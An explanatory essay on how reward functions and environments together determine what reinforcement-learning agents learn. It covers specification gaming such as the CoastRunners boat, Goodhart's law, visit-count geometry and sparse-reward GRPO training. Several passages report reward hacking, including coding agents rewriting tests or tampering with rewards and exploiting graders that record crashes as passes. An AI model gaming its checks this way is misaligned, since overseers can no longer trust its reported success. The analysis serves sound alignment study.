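# Proxy objectives and incentive shaping: how the environment determines the reward an agent receives

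## What are reward, objective and environment, and who sets each?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number. The environment is everything outside the agent that determines what follows from its actions, including whatever computes the reward. Designers use reward as a stand-in for what they want done, but an agent can sometimes earn plenty of reward without doing it. Whether it can depends on what earns reward and on what the environment makes possible.

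*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

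The designers wanted a finished race, while the score counted targets. The course allowed endless circling, since the targets came back and neither fire nor collisions cost the boat enough to matter. And what the agent came to do was circle. People usually tell this as a story about a bad score, which it is, but the course did a good deal of the work. Had the targets stayed down once hit, the same scoring rule would have paid for the lagoon only once, and the boat would have had to move on to earn more. (It might still not have bothered to finish.)

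According to OpenAI, the points were part of the game, and the researchers adopted them as the reward because they seemed close enough to winning. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later described the targets as a "shaping reward", meaning a bonus for intermediate steps, given to make a task easier to learn. That description suggests that someone added the bonus to a reward for racing, but in OpenAI's account there was no reward for racing.

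### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a battery. The model has six parts:

- a set of states S, here just two, battery high and battery low;
- a set of actions A, here searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one, and (on a low battery) going back to recharge;
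- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery stays low with some probability β and runs flat with probability 1 − β;
- a starting state, or a probability distribution μ over starting states;
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number to each state and action. The robot earns 1 for each can and −3 whenever a person has to rescue it;
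- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later reward counts.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects what comes next.

A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that says how the agent acts in each state, possibly with some randomness. "Always search" is a policy, and so is "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The return is the total reward that a policy collects over time, with later reward discounted:

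G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the robot always searches, and γ is 0.9. In the first step it finds two cans and its battery runs low. In the second it finds one can. In the third the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, for a reward of −3. The return over these three steps is 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−3) = 0.47. Without discounting it would be zero, so discounting makes the reckless policy look slightly better, because the penalty comes last and is discounted most. Barto writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches one. In tasks that always end after finitely many steps, designers can set γ to one.

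Because outcomes are partly random, the agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return, meaning the average return over all possible outcomes. This average depends on how often the policy takes each action in each state (its visit counts), and those counts depend on the transition rule and starting state as much as on the policy.

Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control, so anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment. This includes a robot's own motors. It also includes the computation of reward, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot's body, because that computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The model assumes this restriction, but when an agent can edit files on the computer where its tests run, someone has to enforce it.

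### Two rewards, a grader and an aim

The model contains one reward function, but describing failures like the boat's requires two. The true reward would score outcomes exactly as the designer values them. Nobody has written it down for any task of much interest. The proxy reward is the function the designer uses instead. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true reward for an output y to a prompt x as r\*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y). They call the proxy misspecified when it doesn't preserve the true reward's ranking of outputs.

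What matters is whether the proxy ranks answers in the same order as the true reward. The same survey also defines a "proxy gap", r\* − r̃, but a large gap can be harmless. If the proxy scores every answer to a question five points too low, the best answer still ranks first. A tiny gap that affects only some answers can make the proxy rank a worthless answer first.

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. If it also earned reward for taking pieces, it might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Such a proxy often looks sensible to the person who writes it, because good players do take pieces in ordinary play.

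The grader is the test, program, model or person that computes the reward. It may not match the rule its designer had in mind, because graders have bugs. For example, if a test suite crashes and the surrounding script records the crash as a pass, an agent that causes the crash gets full reward.

The agent's objective is what the agent itself pursues, which may differ from both the true and the proxy reward. We can't tell the boat's objective from its behaviour. It would circle in the lagoon whether it pursued points, pursued targets for their own sake, or had no aim and only a trained habit of turning left. Whether trained agents come to want reward is a separate, disputed question. A designer sets the proxy reward directly, but can only influence the agent's objective through training.

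### How a language model learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model is the agent, and its actions are the pieces of text it produces, some of which may be commands to run code or change a file. In a minimal example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the environment consists of a file with a bug, a test that fails because of it, and four permitted actions (view, edit, run the tests, submit). The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

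Larger set-ups have the same structure. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that build web pages. It defines a task as a triple (q, s₀, g) of an instruction, a starting set of files and a grader that the model cannot see. The model works for a limited number of turns, and the grader then gives the finished page a score between 0 and 1. Only the instruction tells the model what to do. The starting files and the grader determine the results of its actions and the reward for them, so both belong to the environment.

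Training then uses the scores to change the model's behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a common method. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a grader scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, to make text like that in the answers with positive values more probable and text like that in the answers with negative values less probable. A further term penalises the model for drifting far from a reference policy, which in the simplest case is the base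 policy, the model's behaviour at the start of the optimisation.

This arithmetic does not depend on how an answer earned its score. If one attempt passes the tests by fixing the bug and another passes by some trick, both get +1.73, and both become more likely.

The model also learns nothing from the comparison when every attempt at a task gets the same score, as Barber and Denain point out. They interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and several wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. An objective can therefore be well specified in the grader and still have no effect on the model, because no attempt achieves it.

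Rewards can come from different kinds of grader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its prediction then serves as the reward. Other companies, or other stages of training, use an AI judge instead of people. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly, which developers call a verifiable reward. Wang and colleagues argue that all of these are lossy summaries of what developers want. That seems right even for verifiable rewards, which many people assume are safe, because a program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

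Developers mix these freely. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its large models, describes reinforcement learning over a wide range of environments that covers reasoning, coding, safety and chat. Barber and Denain found that specialised start-ups, data-labelling firms, makers of office software and the AI companies' own teams all build environments and tasks, and that tasks often sell for $200 to $2,000 each. The person who decides what a model should be like may never see the script that scores it or the files it starts from. Those files can include the answer to the task. An interviewee warned that if a code repository still contains its later history, a model can look up the fix instead of working it out.

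Some practitioners call the grader part of the "task" and use "environment" only for the software around it. The older, wider sense of "environment" includes the transition rule, the starting state and the reward computation. That sense is more useful here because together these determine the reward a policy receives.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, a term from monetary economics. In the early 1970s, central banks began to steer by the money supply to try to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England according to the trade journal Central Banking, described what followed: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first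 reference to Goodhart's law to this paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, which he gave at a Sydney conference in July 1975. The best-known version came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In his own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He had noticed that statistical links broke down most for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The remark gives no way to predict when a measure will stay reliable under pressure.

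*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure M can diverge from a goal G once someone optimises for M.

Random error alone can cause regressional Goodhart. If M is G plus random error, selecting for a high M also selects for a high error, as when the applicant with the best exam result was both good and lucky. If ability and luck follow independent bell curves centered on zero with the same spread, people who score 4 have an average ability of 2. Picking the top scorer is still the best choice available, but that person's ability will on average be lower than the score suggests.

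In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to extreme conditions where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm stronger than it was designed for.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the world changes the relationship between the proxy and the objective. For example, someone who builds enough windmills where the wind is strong will slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a language-model example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score answers by length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

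Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. The standard example is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this form aside, arguing that its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewriting tests and tampering with rewards among the known exploits of coding agents.

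Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four forms often occur together, and it isn't always clear which one a case belongs to. The boat looks extremal, because the score tracked good racing in ordinary play but not in the lagoon. It also looks a lot like cobra farming, including the wait for new targets to appear. But calling it adversarial means assuming the agent has an aim of its own, and scoring 20 percent more points than a human player is not evidence of that.

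## How do objective and environment together fix the reward?

The expected return of a policy is a sum of products. In each product, one factor comes from the reward function and the other from what the policy manages to do in its environment. This follows from the definition of return in a few steps. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π:

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

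At time t the agent is in state s and takes action a with some probability, P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). The average reward at time t is therefore R(s, a) times that probability, added up over all states and actions. That makes J(π) a double sum, over times and over pairs of state and action. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the order of summation makes no difference, and summing over time first gives

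J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · n(s, a), where n(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The first sum runs over all states and actions, and the second over all times. The number n(s, a) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If γ is 0.9, an action that the agent is certain to take at the start adds 1 to its count, and one that it is certain to take two steps later adds 0.81. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) gives the derivation line by line.

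The same identity holds with other ways of counting visits. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the expected number of visits, with a separate count for each time step. For tasks that never end, n can be the long-run fraction of steps in which the agent takes each action in each state, and the sum is then the average reward per step.

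### Which visit counts are attainable

A designer can write any numbers into R. The agent has no such freedom with n. The can-collecting robot can't search on a high battery at every step, because searching runs the battery down. In general, an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere, which gives one equation for each state s:

Σₐ n(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) n(s′, a′)

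The left side is the total count for s. On the right, μ(s) is the probability of starting there, and the last sum counts arrivals from every other state and action (and from s itself), discounted by one step. Besides these equations, no count can be negative. There are no other conditions. Given any numbers that satisfy them, the rule "in state s, take action a with probability n(s, a) / Σ n(s, b)" is a policy that produces exactly those counts. (In a state that the agent never visits, any action will do.)

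The equations contain only the transition rule, the starting state and the discount, not the reward function or the policy. So the environment alone determines which visit counts are attainable.

The attainable counts form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon without dents. Its sides are flat because all the conditions are linear, and it is bounded because the counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ). It has no dents because an agent can toss a coin at the start and follow one of two policies from then on, which makes its visit counts the average of the two policies' counts. That average also satisfies the equations, so some ordinary policy produces it without the coin. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) points out that the polytope has fewer dimensions than there are counts. With two states and two actions there are four counts,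 but two equations constrain them, so the polytope is two-dimensional and can be drawn on paper.

The corners of the polytope, the points that are not mixtures of two other points, are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof that each deterministic policy is a corner. If its counts were a mixture of two other points, both points would have a count of zero wherever the deterministic policy does, since counts can't be negative. Their policies would then take the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they reach, so their counts would be identical to its counts, which contradicts the assumption that the points are different. Conversely, Karwowski and colleagues show that any randomised policy's counts split into those of a deterministic policy and a remainder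 with fewer choices left in it. Repeating the split eventually removes all the randomness. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the same match between corners and deterministic policies for long-run averages.

For any reward function, at least one of these corners is optimal. R can be pictured as a direction in the space of visit counts, and the return as height in that direction. Height changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so a point in the middle of an edge or a face is never higher than every corner around it. If several corners tie for highest, every point between them ties too. The can-collecting robot has two actions to choose from when its battery is high and three when it is low, which makes six deterministic policies. At least one of those six is optimal, whatever the rewards for cans and rescues.

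Conversely, for each corner, some reward function makes that corner the only best point. A designer can therefore get any deterministic policy by choosing the right rewards, but only from among the corners available in the environment. Because the corners are separate points, the best policy doesn't change smoothly with the reward. Several small adjustments to a reward can leave the best policy unchanged, and then one more can move the optimum to a different corner, possibly a distant one.

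Some objectives don't assign a fixed reward to each visit. If the objective is to spend time as evenly as possible across the rooms, a visit to the kitchen is worth more the less often the agent has been there. Milosevic and Scherf study such objectives, whose best point can lie in the interior of the polytope. No reward function R(s, a) can make an interior point the only optimum, because if an interior point is optimal, every other point in the polytope is too.

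### Four parcels and a scanner

Suppose a robot has a shift of 20 steps and four parcels to deliver. Scanning a parcel takes one step and earns a reward of 1. Carrying a scanned parcel to its address takes four more steps and earns 2. Each delivered parcel therefore takes five steps and earns 3 in total. There is no discounting.

First, suppose the scanner reads each parcel only once. The robot can make at most four scans and four deliveries, so it can't earn more than 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 12. Delivering all four parcels takes 20 steps and earns 12, so that is the best policy.

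Now suppose the scanner will read the same parcel again. A robot that scans at every step earns 20, and no parcel leaves the depot. A delivery still earns 2, but it takes four steps, in which the robot could have earned 4 by scanning. If the robot delivers k parcels and spends all its other steps scanning, it earns 20 − 4k + 2k = 20 − 2k. That is 20 for no deliveries, 18 for one and 12 for all four, so each delivery lowers the robot's total reward by 2.

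The return here depends on only two totals, the number of scans and the number of deliveries, so we can flatten the polytope onto two axes. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) uses the same projection, from visit counts to the expected totals of whatever features a reward depends on. With a scanner that reads each parcel once, the attainable totals form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 4), where the first number is scans and the second deliveries. With the other scanner, the corners are (0, 0), (20, 0) and (4, 4). The corner for full delivery is in both triangles and earns 12 in both. The new rule only stretched the triangle along the scanning axis, from 4 to 20. (Locking the robot's way out would have shrunk it along the other axis.)

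Whether the reward function changed from rewarding only the first scan to rewarding every scan depends on where the one-scan rule was implemented. If the scanner doesn't read a parcel a second time, the rule is part of the transitions. If it reads the parcel again but the software doesn't credit the second scan, the rule is part of the reward computation. The robot's best policy is the same either way, and a designer who inherits the scanner may not know which kind it is.

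The designer could have avoided the problem by changing only the rewards. If the reward is a for a scan and b for a delivery, scanning all shift earns 20a and full delivery earns 4a + 4b, so delivery earns more whenever b is more than 4a. With the scan reward at 1, a delivery reward of 5 would have worked with both scanners, and so would giving no reward for scans. But with the first scanner, rewards of 1 per scan and 2 per delivery work just as well as 1 and 5, so the designer could not have told them apart by watching the robot.

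### Treating means as ends

Scanning is only useful because it leads to delivery. Paying for it treats a means as an end, which designers often do on purpose when they add shaping rewards. Some people expect this to be fairly harmless, on the grounds that it leads the agent along the path that a person would take anyway. With the first scanner, it does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask what kind of environment makes it go badly wrong, and answer with an example that has only three states:

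- the common state, with a true reward of 0;
- the instrumental goal, with a true reward of −1;
- the terminal goal, with a true reward of M, a large number.

The agent has two actions, "move" and "stay". From the common state, "move" leads to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. From the instrumental goal, "move" always leads to the terminal goal. The agent can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal for any number of steps, but from the terminal goal it always returns to the common state. Its performance is its long-run average reward per step.

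The best policy is to move whenever possible. A round trip then takes 1/ε steps of waiting on average, plus one step at each goal, and earns M − 1, so the average reward per step is (M − 1) / (1/ε + 2). The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer gets one number wrong. The proxy is correct for the common state and the terminal goal, but it gives the instrumental goal M/20 where the true reward is −1. With M = 20, the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 20. Staying at the instrumental goal now earns a proxy reward of 1 per step. Whether that beats making round trips depends on how long the agent has to wait in the common state:

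| ε | Average steps per round trip | Proxy reward per step from round trips | True reward per step from round trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12 | 1.75 | 1.58 |
| 1/15 | 17 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 1/20 | 22 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 1/100 | 102 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In the first two rows, round trips earn more than 1, so the wrong number does no harm. In the last two they earn less, and an agent that maximises the proxy stays at the instrumental goal and gets the lowest possible true reward. The reward function is the same in every row. By the paper's general condition, when the common state gives no reward, staying maximises the proxy if the proxy reward for the instrumental goal exceeds εM / (1 + ε). A proxy reward of M/20 meets this condition only if ε is below 1/19. At ε = 1/15, the value Marklund and colleagues use to draw the attainable region, M/20 falls just short. With M = 20, the proxy reward for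 the instrumental goal would have to exceed 1.25.

The attainable region is again a triangle, with corners for staying in the common state, staying at the instrumental goal, and making round trips. When ε is small, the round-trip policy spends very little time at the terminal goal, so its corner is barely higher than the edge joining the other two. A slight tilt of the reward is then enough to move the optimum from making round trips to staying at the instrumental goal.

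The paper's main theorem covers a more general kind of error. The value of a state is the total reward, above the long-run average, that an agent can expect if it starts there and acts optimally. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. A proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value. In the example with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the mistaken 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.1. According to the theorem, for any fixed minimum of β above zero, a large enough M and a small enough ε guarantee that the agent ends up with −1 per step. In the proof, ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² suffice. For a β of 0.1, that means waits of more than 30 steps and a terminal reward above 900.

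Marklund and colleagues name two properties of an environment that make this failure likely. First, some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average. The second depot roughly fits this description. A delivery takes four steps and each parcel can be delivered only once, while the agent can scan at every step, which achieves nothing by itself.

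Reward models can also learn this mistake from the human choices they are trained to predict. A common way of fitting them to choices between two short clips of behaviour assumes that people simply add up the reward within each clip. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, both contain zero reward, and the method assumes that people have no preference. But most people would choose the clip in which the robot gets closer, so a reward function fitted to their choices gives some reward for being close.

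Marklund and colleagues prove a strong version of this. If people compare single steps from the same state and judge each by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value function itself, up to a constant. In the three-state example, this full conflation traps the agent even when waits are short. With ε = 1/2, any M above about 2.3 is enough, so a long wait matters mainly when the error is slight.

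Evidence from more complex environments is thin. The best case comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get past a ladder to reach a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The agent can reach the top rung any number of times, but it can be rewarded for finishing the level at most once, because finishing ends the game. A 2026 version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* adds that in a video of the run, the proxy reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder, which fits this explanation. But the theorem covers only the three-state example, and by the paper's own account, its definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly for any real learned reward. The advice to look at the environment as well as the reward, and to ask which rewarded steps an agent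 could repeat forever, does carry over to more complex environments.

### A stated reward as evidence

Designers choose reward values with some environment in mind. The scanner designer's values of 1 and 2 were fine for a scanner that reads each parcel once, but a robot that took them literally would keep scanning when it met the other scanner. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot should instead treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

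In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function for those and tests it on maps that contain nothing else. In use, the robot comes across lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that maximises the function as written may drive straight through it.

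Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the environment where she developed it. Formally, let the reward for a path be w · φ, where φ counts how much of each terrain the path crosses and w gives the weight of each terrain. If w\* holds the true weights, the probability that the designer writes down the weights w̃ is proportional to

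exp(β · w\* · φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average terrain count of the paths that a robot with weights w̃ would take in the development environment. Here β has nothing to do with conflation. It measures how good the robot believes the designer to be at choosing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from w̃ to a probability distribution over the true weights w\*.

The return identity explains why this helps with lava. In Alice's test maps the visit count for lava is zero under every policy. Lava's weight in the true reward is therefore always multiplied by zero, so every possible weight fits her choice equally well. The robot learns a good deal about grass and dirt from what she wrote, but nothing about lava. *Inverse Reward Design* combines this with cautious planning. The robot samples weights from its distribution and picks the path that does best under the worst weights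 in the sample. Some of those weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. The development maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps had 5 percent lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. When the robot could tell the terrains apart directly, it reliably avoided lava if it used their method, but often did not if it took the proxy literally. The method still helped in a harder version, where the robot received only 50 noisy measurements per cell and none of them directly indicated lava. It worked much less well when the designer's rewards depended on a classifier whose only labels were grass, dirt and target, which sometimes labeled lava as target.

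The same reasoning applies to the parcels. With the first scanner, full delivery is the best policy whenever b is above zero and a is above −b. If b is 2, for example, a could be 1, 0 or −1. With the second scanner, setting a to 1 favours endless scanning, while 0 and −1 still favour delivery. A robot that knew its designer had used the first scanner could not conclude that anyone wanted a second scan, so it would have reason to deliver the parcels or to ask.

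The method has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold" in the paper's example. Cautious planning also needs a reference point, because "worst case" means little until one fixes what counts as zero, and the paper's results depended on that choice. The true reward has to be among those that the robot considers possible. Most importantly, the robot has to know the environment in which the designer worked. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps that requirement and takes the development environment as fixed. That environment is easy to specify for a grid world but hard to identify for a language model whose graders come from several companies.

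It is also hard to write a reward that works in every environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who has to write the proxy without knowing the environment. The paper treats an environment as a rule that gives the probability of each outcome under each policy, and defines an outcome's attainability as the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about. Describing one good outcome correctly isn't enough, because it may be unattainable, and the agent will then pursue whatever ranks next. If any given good outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent would go through about a million of them on average before reaching one it could bring about, and the designer must have ranked all of those above the attainable bad outcomes.

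That figure assumes that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. This is far too pessimistic for parcels, where a designer can specify "delivered" once and cover every route to the door. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the number can stay just as high if all the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. How much this matters in practice depends on how well an agent generalises from the cases its designer considered, which their model mostly leaves open.

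## When does an environment give no reward to an objective?

An objective affects what an agent learns only if it can be written as a reward function, some policy can achieve it, policies differ in how far they achieve it, and the grader detects the difference. The agent must also encounter the objective at least once during training. Any of these five conditions can fail on its own, and increasing the reward fixes none of them.

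### Unattainable

An objective is unattainable if no policy can bring it about. Suppose someone locks the parcel depot's delivery door. The visit count for deliveries is zero under every policy, so deliveries add nothing to the return, whether b is 2 or 2,000. The robot can still earn 4 by using the first scanner, or 20 by using the second. Nobody could discover the problem by reading the reward function, which still gives a delivery twice the reward of a scan. Coding tasks can fail in the same way, for example when a test needs a network connection that the test machine blocks.

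### Unaffected

An objective is unaffected if every policy achieves it to the same degree. It may earn plenty of reward, but a reward that is the same for all policies can't favour any of them. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley note in a post on the Alignment Forum that designers of grid worlds often subtract 1 from the reward at every time step so that the agent hurries to its goal. That works if reaching the goal ends the task. The parcel robot's shift lasts 20 steps whatever it does, so the same rule would subtract 20 from every policy's reward without making the robot any quicker.

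*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so every reward function gives them the same return. For example, if the robot can't reach the roof because the depot has no stairs, no reward can teach it to turn left there.

### Unmeasured

Here policies do differ in how far they achieve the objective, but the grader's score doesn't depend on this. Suppose the designer wants parcels to arrive undamaged, but the software records only that a parcel has arrived. An ordinary delivery takes four steps and a careful one takes five. Four ordinary deliveries fill the shift exactly, so if the robot carries even one parcel carefully, it has time for only three deliveries. With the first scanner, its total then falls from 12 to 10, because the care itself earns no reward to make up for the lost delivery.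 Economists know the same problem from staff whose pay depends on only part of their work.

### Unfound

An objective is unfound if some policy could achieve it and the grader would reward it, but the agent never happens to achieve it during training. Suppose only deliveries earn reward, and an untrained robot picks one of four directions at random at each step. If only one sequence of four moves leads to the address, each attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of success.

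Under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method from *DeepSeek-R1*, the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because their scores are equal. With eight attempts per group, all of the robot's attempts fail in about 97 percent of groups. In general, if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). At a success rate of 2 percent, the bottom of the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, all eight attempts fail in 85 percent of groups.

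The problem is much rarer on tasks of medium difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at success rates between 20 and 80 percent, at least 83 percent of groups contain both a success and a failure.

Attempts that all receive zero reward can fail in different ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines a group of eight failed attempts by a model at the same problem. Four used up their text allowance without running any code, and a fifth broke off after one failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the turn limit, but settled on a flawed algorithm. The grader gave all eight a zero, although a teacher could have said something useful about each kind of failure.

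Groups of attempts that all fail are common on hard problems. With ordinary GRPO, the model in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) solved only about 35 percent of a hard set of problems within 16 attempts each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model fails more problems whatever the reason it is worse.

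Developers and researchers have tried many remedies:

- *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts the model's attempts partway through a reference solution, and adjusts how much of the solution it gives away to keep the success rate near a target.
- Curriculum training begins with easier problems, so that the model has some chance of success by the time it meets the hard ones.
- *Train Less, Learn More* varies the number of attempts from problem to problem.
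- *Self-Retrospection Distillation* gives a teacher model information about what went wrong in the failed attempts, and trains the original model to imitate the teacher.
- Other methods, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys, change the arithmetic so that equal scores still produce an update, for instance by using how uncertain the model was about each word.

If all eight attempts at a problem score zero, the scores contain no information about what a success would look like. A remedy has to get that information from somewhere else, such as a reference solution, an easier problem, more attempts or the content of the failures. Remedies that only change the arithmetic applied to the scores therefore look the least promising for problems the model has never solved, although they may help on problems it solves occasionally. No remedy helps if the objective is unattainable, and we can't tell from the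 scores alone whether an objective is unattainable or just hard to reach.

### Inexpressible

Some objectives can't be encoded by any reward function of the current state and action. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through reward alone. She might have any of three kinds of task in mind:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should earn the maximum, while every other policy earns less;
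- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might prefer histories in which Bob reaches the goal within thirty steps, and next those in which he at least gets halfway within twenty.

For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks and environments for which no reward function works. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever that is.

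Two junctions are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a robot passes junction A and then junction B on every trip, and can turn left or right at each. Write A(L) for the reward for turning left at A, and so on. The four policies earn:

- left, left: A(L) + B(L)
- right, right: A(R) + B(R)
- left, right: A(L) + B(R)
- right, left: A(R) + B(L)

The first two returns have the same sum as the last two. If both consistent policies earn the maximum return V, the two inconsistent ones must therefore earn 2V between them. Neither can earn more than V, so each earns exactly V. Any reward function that makes both consistent policies optimal therefore makes the inconsistent ones optimal too. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only rescales the rewards at B. Geometrically, the visit counts of the four policies form the corners of a square, with the consistent policies diagonally opposite.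 Return is linear in visit counts, so it can't be highest at only those two corners.

Abel and colleagues also recognize a weaker form of success, in which every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one but the acceptable policies needn't earn the same. Suppose the task is to turn left at least once. No reward function makes all three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse, but a reward of 1 per left turn gives the acceptable ones 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one 0. The task of always turning the same way fails even this weaker standard, because the two consistent policies can't both earn more than both of the others.

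These failures also occur in tasks chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the inexpressible share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Alice can check her task in advance. Returns are linear in the rewards, so her requirements become linear inequalities, and an efficient algorithm either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. She needs to know the environment, because a task can be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward function working in both.

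A richer state solves the problem at the junctions. If the state at B includes which way the robot turned at A, the designer can give a reward of 1 for repeating the turn, and the robot earns it only on consistent trips. This adds little to the state, because the robot has to remember only one turn. Tasks that depend on the whole past are harder, since the number of possible histories grows very fast with their length.

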